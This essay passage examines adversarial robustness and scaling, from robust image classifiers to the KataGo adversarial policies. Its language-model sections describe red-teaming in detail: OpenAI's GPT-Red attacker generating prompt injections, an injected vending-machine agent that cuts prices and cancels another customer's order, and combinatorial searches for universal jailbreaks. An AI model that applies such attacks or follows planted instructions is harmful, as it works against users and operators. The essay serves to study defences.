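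The theorists designed this task to be hard, and nobody has shown that photographs share its structure. If they did, no realistic amount of scaling would make a classifier robust. The rise from 45.8% to 73.71% on CIFAR-10 suggests that they don't, or at least not entirely.

### A scaling law for robust training

Bartoldson and colleagues measured what scale contributes in practice. They trained eight sizes of network, from 6 million to 316 million parameters, on 5 million to 100 million pictures. CIFAR-10 has only 50,000 training pictures, so they made the rest with image generators, using seven settings that gave pictures of different quality. After 238 training runs, they described the loss as

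loss = A/N^α + B/D^β + E

where N is the number of parameters, D is the number of pictures and E is a floor that remains however large N and D become. The loss combines errors on unaltered pictures with errors under attack. In the full version, B and E both rise as the generated pictures become less realistic, so poor pictures make each example less useful and also raise the floor. The researchers fitted the main constants to 40 runs on their best generated pictures and the quality terms to three other datasets. The result also predicted the losses on two datasets that they had left out of the fit.

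The formula implies that parameters and pictures should grow at about the same rate. By this standard, the previous record holder, with 267 million parameters, was too large for the data it had trained on. A network with 79 million parameters, trained on more pictures with the same compute, reached 71.59%, compared with 70.69% for the larger one.

Their largest run used 500 million training examples and more than 10^21 operations, and produced the model that leads RobustBench, with 73.71% accuracy under attack. They estimated that matching human accuracy, around 90%, would take about 10^30 operations even with an unlimited supply of perfect training pictures. Running that many operations would take 25,000 of the best graphics processors available in 2024 about 3,000 years.

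Increasing compute a billionfold, from 10^21 to 10^30 operations, would add about 16 points, or slightly less than two points on average for each tenfold increase. The earlier increases would add more than the later ones. Extrapolating over nine orders of magnitude is very uncertain, and the estimate assumes that training methods stay the same. Better methods can replace some of the compute. Balancing model size and data was already enough to match the previous record with 20% less compute.

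### No movement and slow movement

"Scaling has not fixed robustness" can mean that the exponents in the scaling law are zero, so models of every size fail equally often. It could also mean that the exponents are positive but small, so failures become rarer only with enormous increases in scale.

Ordinary training looks like the first situation when the attacker can search for small pixel changes. CLIP scored 0.0%, as did the much smaller and older classifiers. That score could hide some progress, because if a model's nearest errors moved from 1 step away to 3, it would still score zero against an attacker allowed 4 steps. Adversarial training on CIFAR-10 clearly fits the second situation.

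The floor on loss is a further limit. With perfect training pictures, Bartoldson and colleagues predicted a loss of 0.53 at 10^25 operations and a floor of 0.48, so the last 100,000-fold increase in compute would reduce the loss very little. With pictures from one of the better existing generators, they predicted 0.61 and 0.56. The floor for perfect pictures corresponds to a maximum accuracy of about 90%, which neither more parameters nor more data would raise.

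### Pictures that no longer match their labels

Mistakes in the test may help explain the ceiling. An answer counts as wrong if it differs from the original picture's label, even when the attack has made a horse look like something else.

Bartoldson and colleagues checked this on the 2,629 test pictures, out of 10,000, that their best model got wrong under attack. Three members of the research team and OpenAI's GPT-4 labelled the altered pictures, and the three people then labelled the originals. The people got about 64% of the altered pictures right on average, an accuracy about 25% lower than on the originals. If they and GPT-4 would also have been right on every picture the model got right, the people's overall accuracy would be 90.46%, very close to the predicted ceiling, and GPT-4's would be 85.31%.

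A picture counted as valid if at least two of the four people labelled it correctly, or if one did so with high confidence. 727 pictures were invalid, and some of these no longer showed anything recognisable. For 39% of the invalid pictures, most of the people gave the same wrong answer as the model, as if the attack had made the picture look like a different animal.

Removing the invalid pictures raises the model's accuracy to 79.49% and the people's to 96.46%, but the gap between them stays at about 17 points. So invalid pictures can explain why the ceiling is well below 100%, but not why the model does worse than people.

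The comparison also favours the people, because their 90.46% accuracy was measured on pictures altered to fool the model. An attack that could adjust each picture to one person's mistakes might well lower that person's accuracy further. The close match to the predicted ceiling could also be partly luck, since only three people were tested, all from the research team, and a different model would have produced different altered pictures.

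A classifier that resists small pixel changes may still categorize images very differently from people. In *Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization*, Reznik, Sipper and colleagues (2026) took four adversarially trained ImageNet classifiers and searched for generated pictures that two of them confidently put in different classes. They then asked 60 people to choose between the two classes. Each classifier agreed with people 48.6% to 51.3% of the time on the pictures designed to make it disagree with another model, while the majority choice of the other participants matched a person's choice about 86% of the time.

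The average had to be near 50%, because whenever two models disagree and a person must choose between their answers, exactly one model matches the person. But no classifier did noticeably better than the others, although the most robust was 62.3% accurate under the standard attack and the least robust 42.2%. A fairer test used 17 other robust models that had not been involved in making the pictures. Their answers matched people's 67.3% of the time on average, while people agreed with one another 81.3% of the time. Reznik and colleagues conclude that robustness and agreement with people are separate properties. Their search did not have to stay close to a real photograph, so it was outside the threat model the classifiers were trained for.

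### Larger pictures and web-scale data

The ceiling on CIFAR-10 may not apply to larger pictures, where robust training started later and has had less compute relative to the difficulty of the task. *Scaling and Taming Adversarial Training with Synthetic Data*, presented in 2025, reports 71.54% accuracy on ImageNet under the standard set of attacks that RobustBench uses. If the limit on pixel changes was also the same, that is about 12 points above the leaderboard's best entry. The improvement came from more generated pictures, larger models and changes to the training procedure. Scaling up was difficult because the loss began to oscillate and the models then overfitted to the attacks they trained on.

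*Double Visual Defense* (2025) applies adversarial training to a CLIP model from the start, using DataComp-1B, a collection of more than a billion captioned pictures from the web. Earlier robust versions of CLIP usually added adversarial training to a finished model. The paper then uses its CLIP model to build a chatbot that can see, and trains the chatbot against further attacks that change each pixel value by up to 4 or 8 steps. The nine-fold increase in compute per training step evidently doesn't completely prevent training on web-scale data, at least when the attacks use three to five rounds instead of ten.

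More adversarial training still protects mainly against the changes it includes. Zimmerli and colleagues found that extra adversarial training made classifiers better at handling changes to a picture's structure but not to its colours. Mądry's digit classifier likewise resisted changes as large as those in its training, but its accuracy fell sharply when the changes were slightly larger.

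## Language models defended with training, reasoning time and filters

Adversarial training has improved image classifiers slowly, but the best-defended language models have recently improved much faster. In July 2026, OpenAI reported that its new flagship model, GPT-5.6 Sol, failed on only 0.05% of one kind of attack by a strong automated attacker. Results like this are the best evidence against the claim that worst-case performance resists scaling.

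A jailbreak makes a model give harmful help that its developer trained it to refuse. A prompt injection makes a model follow an attacker's instructions over those of the developer or user. The injection is direct when the attacker types it into the chat, and indirect when the attacker plants it in something the model processes during a task, such as an email or a web page. Indirect injections are the main worry for agents, because the victim may be a user who asked for something harmless.

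### Training an attacker and its defenders together

In place of the gradient search used to train image classifiers, OpenAI used a language model that learns to attack. Wallace, Choquette-Choo and colleagues (2026), in *GPT-Red*, describe how this attacker, also named GPT-Red, learned through self-play, in which an attacker and a varied group of defender models train at the same time by competing. One round goes as follows:

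1. The training program picks an ordinary task, such as fixing some code, and a defender model to do it.
2. It picks a place where an outsider could plausibly have planted text, such as one search result, and gives the attacker a goal, such as making the defender leak simulated private data.
3. The attacker drafts an attack, tries it on the defender and revises it in light of the response. When the attacker is satisfied or out of time, it submits a final version.
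4. Automatic checks reject any attack that breaks the rules, for example by changing text that a real outsider couldn't reach. A rejected attack earns nothing.
5. The program plants the final attack and lets the defender continue its task from that point.
6. The program scores both models, and reinforcement learning adjusts each of them.

The attacker earns a reward when a valid attack achieves its goal. The defender earns one when it resists the attack and finishes its original task. Without the second condition, a defender could do well by ignoring all outside material, which would make it useless. The rewards are usually not zero-sum, since both sides can end up with nothing when the defender resists the attack but fails the task.

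The third step makes this a guided search. In a separate test, Wallace and colleagues compared an attacker that revised its drafts with one that made the same number of independent attempts. The attacker that revised broke more targets, and its advantage grew with the number of attempts.

Attackers trained against a single defender often settled on a narrow class of attacks. In a run with nine defenders, the attacker learned to probe each one for its own weaknesses, and attacks that beat one defender did not always beat the others.

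GPT-Red started as a copy of GPT-5.5, OpenAI's best model at the time. Its training used roughly as much compute as the reinforcement learning stage of a recent GPT-5 production model. Wallace and colleagues describe it as the largest safety training run anyone had documented. OpenAI's *Continuously hardening ChatGPT Atlas against prompt injection attacks* (2025) had already described an automated attacker, also built with reinforcement learning, for testing the company's browser agent.

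GPT-5.6 was not among the defenders. After finishing GPT-Red, OpenAI used it to generate prompt injections for GPT-5.6's training. For indirect injections, the researchers ranked the attacks by how often they succeeded, trained GPT-5.6 on the weaker half and kept the stronger half for testing. OpenAI had also used earlier versions of GPT-Red to help train each production model since GPT-5.2.

### How much stronger the defended model is

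OpenAI's own summary, *GPT‑Red* (2026), compares GPT-Red with human testers on scenarios it had not trained on, taken from a public competition in indirect prompt injection. GPT-Red found a working attack on GPT-5.1, an older model, in 84% of the scenarios, while the humans had found one in 13%. Much of GPT-Red's advantage came from being able to test drafts on the target. GPT-5.5 with no special training did about as well as the humans when it had to write a single attack without testing it, and far better when it could test drafts first. Wallace and colleagues add that humans may still find kinds of attack that GPT-Red would not consider.

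GPT-Red also attacked a real AI agent that runs a vending machine in OpenAI's office. After practising on a simulation, it achieved all three of its goals: cutting the price of an expensive item to $0.50, ordering a new item worth over $100 and offering it for $0.50, and cancelling another customer's order.

GPT-5.6 resisted GPT-Red much better than its predecessors did. On OpenAI's hardest benchmark for direct injections, it failed one-sixth as often as the company's best production model from four months earlier. It also resisted 95.9% of one class of attack discovered by an early version of GPT-Red, compared with only 5.2% for GPT-5.1. In the competition scenarios, GPT-Red's average success rate per attempt fell below 4%, even though it could test its drafts on GPT-5.6. None of the human-written attacks from the competition worked.

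Unlike adversarially trained image classifiers, GPT-5.6 showed no loss in ordinary abilities, and OpenAI found no sign that it had become safer by refusing legitimate requests.

These results contradict the strongest version of the thesis, that extra compute does little for worst-case performance however developers use it. They are consistent with the narrower claim that ordinary scaling doesn't close the robustness gap, because OpenAI used the compute to train against attack. Scale still helped indirectly, because GPT-Red's skill came partly from GPT-5.5's general ability. A more capable model can therefore become a better attacker and generate better training data for its successor, a cycle OpenAI expects to continue.

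Whether it favours the defender in the long run depends on how much compute an outside attacker needs to keep up. In the smaller models that Howe and colleagues studied, that amount grew more slowly than the defender's own compute. Wallace and colleagues did not measure this for GPT-5.6, and they write that robustness "remains far from solved".

### What a failure rate of 0.05% means

The 0.05% figure covers GPT-Red's direct injections against GPT-5.6 Sol. It is a mean over all of GPT-Red's attempts in environments that OpenAI held out of training, so it doesn't show how many scenarios a persistent attacker could break.

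If every scenario had the same 1 in 2,000 chance of failure on each independent attempt, the retry formula gives even odds of a break after about 1,400 attempts. But the same mean could come from a few weak scenarios among many that never fail. The table shows the share of scenarios broken in three hypothetical cases, each with a mean failure rate of 0.05%.

| How the failures are spread | Broken after 10 attempts each | After 1,400 | After 100,000 |
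|---|---|---|---|
| Every scenario fails 1 time in 2,000 | 0.5% | 50% | almost 100% |
| 1 scenario in 100 fails 1 time in 20, the rest never | 0.4% | 1% | 1% |
| 1 scenario in 1,000 fails half the time, the rest never | 0.1% | 0.1% | 0.1% |

Someone defending one particular system would much prefer the last two cases, because that system would probably never fail. For an attacker who doesn't care which system gets hit, the chance of success is initially the same in every case, 1 in 2,000 if the attacker picks a scenario at random for each attempt. The attacker would need about 1,400 attempts for an even chance of succeeding at least once. After the first success, the last case is the best one for the attacker, who now knows of a scenario that fails half the time.

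Results from Anthropic suggest that real failures can be very unevenly spread. Superalign, a secondary source, reproduces the company's figures for an agent that operates a computer through its screen. With safeguards off, an automated attacker succeeded on 17.8% of targets with one attempt and 78.6% within 200. If every target had been equally easy and every attempt independent, ten attempts would have broken 86% of them and 200 would have broken practically all, but about a fifth were not broken. An agent restricted to coding tools never failed in 200 attempts, with or without safeguards.

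A success rate per scenario at several budgets would show how GPT-5.6's failures against GPT-Red are spread, but not how the model would do against other attackers.

### Unfamiliar attacks

OpenAI's own tests give some idea of how well GPT-5.6's training carries over. Wallace and colleagues tested it on the stronger half of GPT-Red's indirect injections, on datasets left out of training, and on agentic coding, a whole field also left out. It resisted between just over 50% and 89% of these attacks. The researchers made the test hard on purpose, and scoring errors prevent any model from reaching 100% on some of it. Still, the failure rates are hundreds of times higher than 0.05%, even though the attacks came from the same attacker.

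An attacker who studies the defence could do better. In *The Attacker Moves Second*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) broke twelve published defences for language models by adapting their attacks to each one.

OpenAI's models still resist indirect prompt injections less well than direct ones. TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* (2026) found this pattern in the GPT-5.6 system card, the safety report that accompanies the model. According to Cross's *GPT-6 Sol Scores 97.13% on Indirect Injection Defense* (2026), OpenAI reported in October that the newer GPT-6 Sol resisted 99.99% of direct injections and 97.13% of indirect ones. If attempts of each type were independent and equally likely to succeed, an attacker would need about 6,900 direct attempts for an even chance of at least one success, but only 24 indirect ones. An agent has to use outside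 material to do its job, which probably makes an instruction planted there harder to separate from the rest.

Jailbreaks are a further test, because GPT-Red had less training on them. OpenAI reports that GPT-5.6 Sol refused 59% of requests in a set of jailbreak tests about cyberattacks, and that its successor, GPT-6 Astra, refused 91.5%. The share that got through fell nearly fivefold, from 41% to 8.5%. OpenAI attributes the improvement to new training techniques for robustness.

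Benchmarks of known attacks now reveal little about worst-case performance. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6* (2026) reports that an updated GPT-5.6 Sol scored a perfect 1.000 in August 2026 on known injections that arrive through connected apps. But GPT-5.3 Instant, a much earlier model, had already scored 0.998, so the test had almost no room to show an improvement. A fixed collection of attacks becomes an ordinary test set once developers can train on similar examples, as ImageNet-A did for image classifiers.

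### More time to reason

Developers can also use compute for defence while a model is answering. A reasoning model writes out intermediate steps before its final answer, and developers can let it write more of them. Zaremba, Nitishinskaya and colleagues (2025) tested whether longer reasoning alone makes a model harder to attack in *Trading Inference-Time Compute for Adversarial Robustness*. They used two early reasoning models from OpenAI, o1-preview and o1-mini, and did no adversarial training for the tasks they studied. In many of their tests, the attack success rate fell towards zero as the models used more compute for reasoning.

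This challenges the thesis more directly than GPT-Red does, because nobody had trained the models against these particular attacks. Extra reasoning apparently let the models apply general rules to attacks they had never seen. Timm, Struppek and colleagues (2026) also write in *AI Security Leaderboard* that higher reasoning settings generally make a model harder to jailbreak. The model has more chances to notice that something is wrong, and a separate monitor has more reasoning to check.

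Zaremba and colleagues found that extra reasoning helped less where the rules were ambiguous, because an attacker could look for a harmful request that the rules arguably allowed. Attackers could also target the reasoning itself, by getting the model to cut it short or waste effort on something irrelevant.

In *Does More Inference-Time Compute Really Help Robustness?*, Wu, Xiang and colleagues (2025) confirmed that smaller open models can benefit from longer reasoning, but objected that the tests had assumed attackers could not see the intermediate steps. If attackers can see them, the reasoning may leak harmful information even when the final answer is a refusal. Each further step is another chance for a leak, so the attacker benefits from the retry formula within a single answer. In their experiments with visible reasoning, longer reasoning made models less robust.

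Hiding the reasoning solves only part of this problem. Some models use tools while reasoning, so an attack can do damage before the final answer. Attackers may also find ways to extract the hidden steps.

Earlier tests had shown that the benefit of extra reasoning faded when attackers could use the model's gradients or alter pictures. In *Get RICH or Die Scaling*, McDonald, Lei and colleagues (2025) proposed that reasoning helps to the extent that the model's training data resemble the components of the attacked input. For example, reasoning can help a model ignore an instruction in a picture only if the model's visual part represents the picture correctly.

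One of their tests used InternVL 3.5, an open model that handles both pictures and text. More reasoning added little robustness to the ordinary version, but it added a significant amount after the researchers had made the part that processes pictures more robust. Reasoning time therefore seems to multiply the benefits of adversarial training and to do little for a model without it.

Developers also pay for longer reasoning on ordinary requests, not just on attacks. In its August report on GPT-5.6, OpenAI measured safety at the lowest reasoning settings because these account for the vast majority of use. At those settings, and without the public version's filters, the updated GPT-5.6 Sol was only about as resistant as its recent predecessors to jailbreaks in which the attacker adapts over a conversation. Wallace and colleagues tested GPT-5.6 against injections at high reasoning settings, so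 the robustness they measured may not be what most users get.

### Filters around the model

A company that hosts its own model can add further defences. One filter can check the request and another the answer, while monitors check the model's reasoning or its internal activity. If 1% of attacks succeed against the model and a filter misses 1% of harmful answers, only 1 attack in 10,000 gets past both, provided the failures are independent. They are unlikely to be fully independent, because a disguise that works on the model may also work on the filter, and attackers will search for one that works on both.

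Companies can also watch for suspicious accounts and restrict them, which limits the number of attempts without changing the chance that each one succeeds. A four-digit code protects a bank card well because a thief who gets three guesses at 10,000 possible values has a 0.03% chance of finding it. Against a blind attacker who needs 1,400 attempts, closing the account after 20 could help more than lowering the failure rate further, unless new accounts are cheap.

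Layers of defense are useful partly because training can go wrong. *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026), by the outside tester SecureBio, describes an early version of OpenAI's current flagship with its biological filters turned off. This version rarely refused requests for help in evading biosecurity screening, unlike similar early versions of previous models. After SecureBio reported the problem, OpenAI supplied an updated version that refused every request in the test. Versions with the full public safeguards had refused them throughout. The newer model had evidently lost a protection that older ones had, and the other layers made up for the loss.

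### What it costs to find a universal jailbreak

FAR.AI, which published the best-known early statement of the thesis in 2023, compared the defences of four companies' flagship models in July 2026. Timm and colleagues collected 67 building blocks for jailbreaks, mostly adapted from public sources. Of the more than 100 million possible combinations, they tested 1,000 chosen at random and another 500 put together by an experienced tester. They included only fixed attacks, which don't change in response to the model's answers.

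The researchers looked for universal jailbreaks, defined as attacks that work on at least 75% of the harmful requests in a domain. The five domains were chemical weapons, biological weapons, radiological and nuclear weapons, explosives, and cyberattacks. To save money, they first tried each combination on eight requests per domain. Combinations that worked on at least half of these went on to 24 requests, and those that passed that round went on to the full set of 72.

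| Model | Developer | Universal jailbreaks among 1,000 random combinations | Among 500 expert combinations | Average cost of finding one by random search |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.5 | SpaceXAI | 63 | 385 | $58 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | Google DeepMind | 18 | 231 | $278 |
| Claude Fable 5 | Anthropic | 0 | 0 | above $14,200 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | OpenAI | 0 | 0 | above $14,200 |

The costs assume that the attacker already has FAR.AI's tools. A second estimate, which accounts for near-duplicate attacks and the cost of confirming that an attack is reliable, is $102 to $206 for Grok 4.5 and $307 to $581 for Gemini 3.1 Pro, depending on the domain. It excludes biology, where random search found no universal jailbreak in either model.

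The $14,200 figure is a lower bound set by the size of the search. If none of 1,000 random combinations works, one can be 95% confident that fewer than about 3 in 1,000 of all such combinations do, and the minimum cost follows from that. The true cost could be slightly above $14,200 or far higher. Testing more combinations without success would raise the bound even if the model stayed the same.

The spread is hard to explain by scale, because all four were their developers' flagship models and the costs differ by a factor of more than a hundred. Scale may still have contributed, since Timm and colleagues did not compare the models' general capability or size.

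Comparisons within a single model avoid that problem. Random search found a universal jailbreak for chemical weapons in Grok 4.5 at an estimated cost of $102, but the full search found none for biological weapons. Parameter count can't explain this difference, because it is the same in both domains. Among the expert combinations, the previous version, Grok 4.3, had ten universal jailbreaks for biology, while Grok 4.5 had none. In every other domain, Grok 4.5 had about as many as Grok 4.3, or more. The improvement in biology therefore seems to have come from work on that domain rather than from a general gain from scale.

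*Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), FAR.AI's summary of the results, reaches a similar conclusion. Every weakness the testers found belongs to a known class of attack, and other companies already use defences against those attacks in public products. Timm and colleagues attribute the strength of the two best models to more than a year of work on layered defences. *Scaling Our Impact, Accelerating Critical Research* (2025) reported that FAR.AI had found critical vulnerabilities in the safeguards of GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4, the predecessors of the two models that withstood the attacks.

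Investment and scale are not entirely separate, however, because scale may make better defences possible even if it does not provide them by itself. A monitor that checks a model's reasoning needs a model that reasons, and OpenAI built its automated attacker from its most capable model.

A clean result on the leaderboard is also weaker than it may seem. FAR.AI's head, Adam Gleave, said in the Cognitive Revolution podcast episode *Is Offense or Defense Dominant?* that the test was deliberately not the hardest possible one. Timm and colleagues left out adaptive attacks, which they note can be particularly effective against the most robust models, because running them across so many requests would have cost too much. The leaderboard therefore measures what a blind or moderately informed search can do, whereas premise 3 concerns an attacker who adapts.

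GPT-5.6 Sol has failures that the leaderboard missed. OpenAI used more than 700,000 hours of graphics processor time to search automatically for universal jailbreaks in the GPT-5.6 models. AI Frontiers' *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here’s How to Fix It* nonetheless reports a universal jailbreak that got GPT-5.6 Sol to help with cyberattacks.

### How long experts need

The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests leading models, measures the work factor in hours of expert labour. Its testers can adapt their attacks, so their results usefully complement the leaderboard. *State of Jailbreaks* (Davies, December 2025) reported that the institute had broken the safeguards of every leading system it tested, but that the time needed to do so for some models had risen from 10 minutes to 7 hours within six months.

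That is a 42-fold increase in the work factor. If it rose 42-fold again over the next six months, breaking such a model would take about 300 hours, or nearly two months of full-time work for one expert. The trend is not guaranteed to continue, and Davies emphasises that attackers improve along with defenders. Seven hours is also only one working day, which is little protection against a skilled and determined attacker.

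The institute's figures on the role of scale are consistent with FAR.AI's. Models' scores on capability benchmarks explained only 9.7% of the variation in their resistance to jailbreaks. Getting a model to help with biological misuse, where developers have concentrated much of their effort, took about 5 hours, compared with about 10 minutes for other harmful content. Davies attributes the gains to this kind of engineering rather than to greater intelligence. Open-weight models, which anyone can download and run without the developer's filters, were about 15 times easier to break than closed ones.

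## Cases that separate the adversary from the difficulty of the task

According to statement 5, the kind of measure explains which gaps closed, not the difficulty of the task. Testing this requires cases where one changes and the other stays the same. Go is the best case because researchers can keep the rules, board and program fixed and change only the opponent.

### A superhuman program that loses to a weak player

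In Go, two players take turns placing stones on a 19 by 19 grid. A player captures a group of stones by surrounding it, and whoever controls more of the board at the end wins. KataGo, the leading open-source Go program, combines a neural network with search. The network suggests likely moves and estimates each side's chance of winning, and the search plays out the promising moves and evaluates the resulting positions. Each step of the search is called a visit, and more visits per move make the program stronger.

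KataGo learned by playing against itself. This gives some reason to expect it to be robust, because its training opponent always played to win, and an idealised form of self-play provably converges to a strategy that no opponent can exploit.

Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022), in *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, trained programs solely to beat KataGo. These attackers could place stones or pass, like any player. They could also run KataGo's network on any position, but couldn't see its parameters. Each attacker began with random parameters and trained by playing against copies of KataGo that did not learn during the attack. It used KataGo's network to predict its opponent's replies. It first played weak early versions of KataGo, then later versions, then versions with more search.

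One attacker learned to make KataGo pass too early, which ended the game while the attacker was ahead on points. It won 99.9% of games against KataGo playing without search, and training it took 0.13% of the compute used to train KataGo. After the researchers added a rule that stopped these early passes, the attacker lost all 1,000 games.

The researchers then trained another attacker against the patched version of KataGo. This one leads KataGo to build a ring of stones around a group of the attacker's, then surrounds the ring and captures it. KataGo's estimated chance of winning typically stays above 99% for most of the game, often until one move before the capture. This "cyclic" attack won 97.3% of 1,000 games against the unpatched KataGo at 4,096 visits per move, a setting at which KataGo is much stronger than the best human players. Training the attacker took about 14% as much compute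 as training KataGo.

KataGo beats professional Go players but loses to an adversarial program that human amateurs beat easily, so the difficulty of playing Go well can't explain its losses.

Kellin Pelrine, a Go expert on the team, learned the attack from game records and, without a computer's help, used it to win more than 90% of games against a top-ranked KataGo bot. Pelrine won even after giving the bot nine free stones, a head start that would normally make a human professional almost certain to beat any opponent.

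In July 2026, KataGo played a match against Shin Jin-seo, the world's top-ranked player. Shin had a two-stone head start, worth about 17 points, and KataGo had only 20 seconds per move (羊城晚报, *韩国棋手申真谞九段，力克人工智能KataGo！*, 2026). Shin lost the first game badly and won the other two (강, *'알파고 충격 10년' AI 넘어선 '신'의 한수…신진서, 카타고에 역전승*, 2026). The comparison with Pelrine's games is rough because the versions and settings differed, but the best ordinary player needed a head start to win, while Pelrine could beat KataGo after giving it a much bigger one.

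### What deeper search adds

More search scales KataGo without retraining it. The cyclic attacker's win rate fell from 97.3% at 4,096 visits to 82% at one million and 72% at ten million, although the last two figures come from only 50 games each.

The attacker went from 36 wins per loss to 2.6, a 14-fold drop, when KataGo searched about 2,400 times as much. Each tenfold increase in search roughly halved the attacker's odds. If the trend continued, KataGo would need around 160 million visits per move to win half its games. Ten million visits take more than an hour per move on high-end consumer hardware, so 160 million would take most of a day. The estimate also assumes that the attacker stays the same, and this one had trained against KataGo using at most 131,072 visits.

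### Three defences

In December 2022, KataGo's developers began starting 0.08% of its training games from positions taken from cyclic attacks. The original attacker won none of its 50 games against a network from May 2023, even when that network used only 32 visits per move. Wang and colleagues then trained the attacker further, adding about half of its original training compute, and it won 47% of games when the network used 4,096 visits per move.

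*Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, by Tseng, McLean and colleagues, tested later KataGo networks, which had more than twice as much of this training, and two other defences. The first was nine rounds of adversarial training, with a new attacker trained in each round. The defender played 18% of its games against the latest attacker and the rest against itself. The second replaced KataGo's convolutional network, which combines information from small neighbourhoods of the board, with a transformer, which can relate distant points directly. KataGo's developer had suggested that convolution might cause the program to misjudge large rings.

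None of the defences withstood new attackers. The figures for the cyclic attack on the December 2023 network come from the researchers' website, *Adversarial policies in Go*.

| Defence | New attack | Defender's visits per move | Attacker's win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Selected positions, December 2023 network | Gift | 512 | 91% |
| Selected positions, December 2023 network | Cyclic | 4,096 | 65% |
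| Selected positions, December 2023 network | Cyclic | 65,536 | 27% |
| Selected positions, May 2024 network | Cyclic, with a larger ring | 65,536 | 56% |
| Nine rounds, attacked by the ninth attacker | Cyclic | 65,536 | 42% |
| Nine rounds, attacked by a newcomer | Cyclic | 512 | 81% |
| Nine rounds, attacked by a newcomer | Cyclic | 4,096 | 4% |
| Transformer | Cyclic | 65,536 | 78% |

In the "gift" attack, KataGo gives away two stones for no reason, and a rule against repeating an earlier position then stops it from recapturing. This brings one of the attacker's dead groups back to life. The gift attacker was trained with 6% as much compute as its victim, and was much less effective against deeper search.

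The May 2024 network had trained on positions from both of the attacks that beat its predecessor. Another cyclic attacker still beat it by making a bigger ring. Pelrine used this version of the attack to beat the December 2023 network at 4,096 visits after only two failed attempts.

The nine rounds made KataGo harder to attack, but how much harder depended on how much it searched. With the defended program limited to 256 visits, the newcomer won more than 60% of games after 500 days of training on one graphics processor. The original attacker had taken longer to start beating the undefended KataGo. At 4,096 visits, the newcomer stopped improving at a 4% win rate. Search seems to help much more after adversarial training, as longer reasoning helped InternVL more once its visual part was robust. But the ninth attacker still won 42% of games at 65,536 visits, after training with 26% of the compute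 that the defended program had used in total.

The defenders did much better against old attackers than new ones. With at least 16 visits per move, the defender in each round could usually beat every attacker from earlier rounds. Producing the attackers took 18 times as much compute as training the defenders against them. Tseng and colleagues conclude that defending against any fixed attack takes little compute, and suggest that training against a large enough collection of attacks might eventually make a Go program fully robust. That would require finding attacks with much less compute or building defenders that learn more from each attack.

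### A missing concept

Perhaps KataGo lost because it never learned how rings of stones work. If so, the adversary only exposed a gap in its competence. *AI Safety in a World of Vulnerable Machine Learning Systems* had considered an explanation of this kind, and KataGo's developer, David Wu, has provided good evidence for it.

In Go Magic's *David Wu on Building KataGo, the Limits of Go AI*, Wu explains that a group of stones survives if it encloses certain empty points, called eyes. Players tell real eyes from false ones with a rule of thumb that works for ordinary groups but not for rings. Rings rarely occur in self-play, so the network evaluates them as if they were ordinary groups. People also find rings confusing at first, but they usually understand them soon after someone explains them.

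This account is probably right, but it competes less directly with the worst-case explanation than it seems to. Suppose a ring decides one ordinary game in 10,000 and KataGo loses every such game. Its average win rate falls by only a hundredth of a percentage point, so the problem would barely show in its record or in ordinary training. But an attacker who can bring about a ring in nearly every game will win nearly every game. The weakness comes from the missing concept, but it causes so many losses, despite being rare in ordinary play, because the attacker searches for it.

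The two explanations lead to different predictions about what happens after KataGo is trained on rings. If it lacks a single concept, enough examples should end the attacks. Wu, KataGo's developer, says it now judges the vast majority of the old problem positions correctly, but that the underlying problem is still unsolved. In a discussion of *Beyond the Board*, the researchers' post about the defences, he lists some of the ways rings differ, including their size, the kind of eye they have, and how many moves it takes to capture each nearby group. Ten such features with three possibilities each would give 59,049 combinations. A person who understands the principle can apply it to all of them, while KataGo seems to need examples of many.

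The gift attack exploits a different weakness. It relies on a rule that makes no difference in more than 99.9% of positions, and the developer found that the network's predictions in the gift positions did not account for the rule at all. So KataGo lacked at least two concepts. However, only cyclic attacks kept working against very deep search, so a program that handled rings correctly might be much harder to beat.

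Nobody has yet shown that such a program exists. Ju, Wu and colleagues, in *Bridging Local and Global Knowledge via Transformer in Board Games*, combined convolution with transformer layers to help a network use information from the whole board. On 24 games supplied by Wang's team, this reduced the estimated probability of a successful cyclic attack from 70.44% to 23.91%. These were old games, though, and a new attacker might do much better. Tseng's team built a transformer that lost 2.5% of games to the original attacker at 512 visits, but 78% to an attacker trained against it, even when the transformer used far more search.

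KataGo now has transformer networks. AI Sensei's *Transformers are here* reports stronger analysis and fewer mistakes in complicated fights, both improvements in ordinary play.

### Tests made from other models' failures

Evidence from Go suggests that an attacker's ability to adapt matters more than whether the inputs were chosen to cause failure. Some AI benchmarks provide another check, because their creators kept the questions that existing models got wrong and then didn't change the test.

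ImageNet-A, the set of photographs that fooled an earlier classifier, also excludes any picture for which either of two ResNet-50 classifiers gave the right answer more than 15% confidence (*Natural Adversarial Examples*, 2019).

*Adversarial NLI* (2019) tests whether a model can tell if one statement follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. People wrote examples to fool a model, researchers trained a new model on those examples, and people then tried to fool the new one. The process ran for three rounds, and researchers set aside some examples from each round for testing.

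Humanity's Last Exam contains expert questions from nearly 1,000 contributors. According to the University of Sydney (2026), its creators tested every question on leading models and rejected any that a model could answer.

| Test | Score around release | Later score |
|---|---|---|
| ImageNet-A | 2.7% (ResNet-101) | 90.2% (CoCa, 2022) |
| Adversarial NLI, third round | 44% (RoBERTa) | 67% (PaLM 2, 2023) |
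| Humanity's Last Exam | 2.7% (GPT-4o) to 8% (o1) | 55.5% (Claude Fable 5, 2026) |

The last figure is from Artificial Analysis' *Humanity's Last Exam*, and newer models have come out since. Guessing would score about 33% on Adversarial NLI, so RoBERTa did only slightly better than chance even after training on examples from all three rounds.

This progress was not obvious in advance. *Towards Robustness of Neural Networks* (2021) found that ten times as much training data raised accuracy on ImageNet-A by less than 10%. Within about a year, models trained in new ways on far more data had overcome most of the difficulty. Scaling combined with better methods therefore worked even on tests made hard by selecting examples that models had failed.

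The same work found that adversarial training lowered accuracy on ImageNet-A, although it is the best-established protection against small pixel changes. CLIP, by contrast, does well on ImageNet-A but fails completely when an attacker can search for pixel changes. If both kinds of failure came from a general difficulty in recognising objects, one would expect the same methods to help with both. But ImageNet-A uses natural photographs and pixel attacks use altered images, so the two tests differ in more than whether the attacker can adapt. Go is a cleaner test of adaptivity, because the old and new attackers both used rings.

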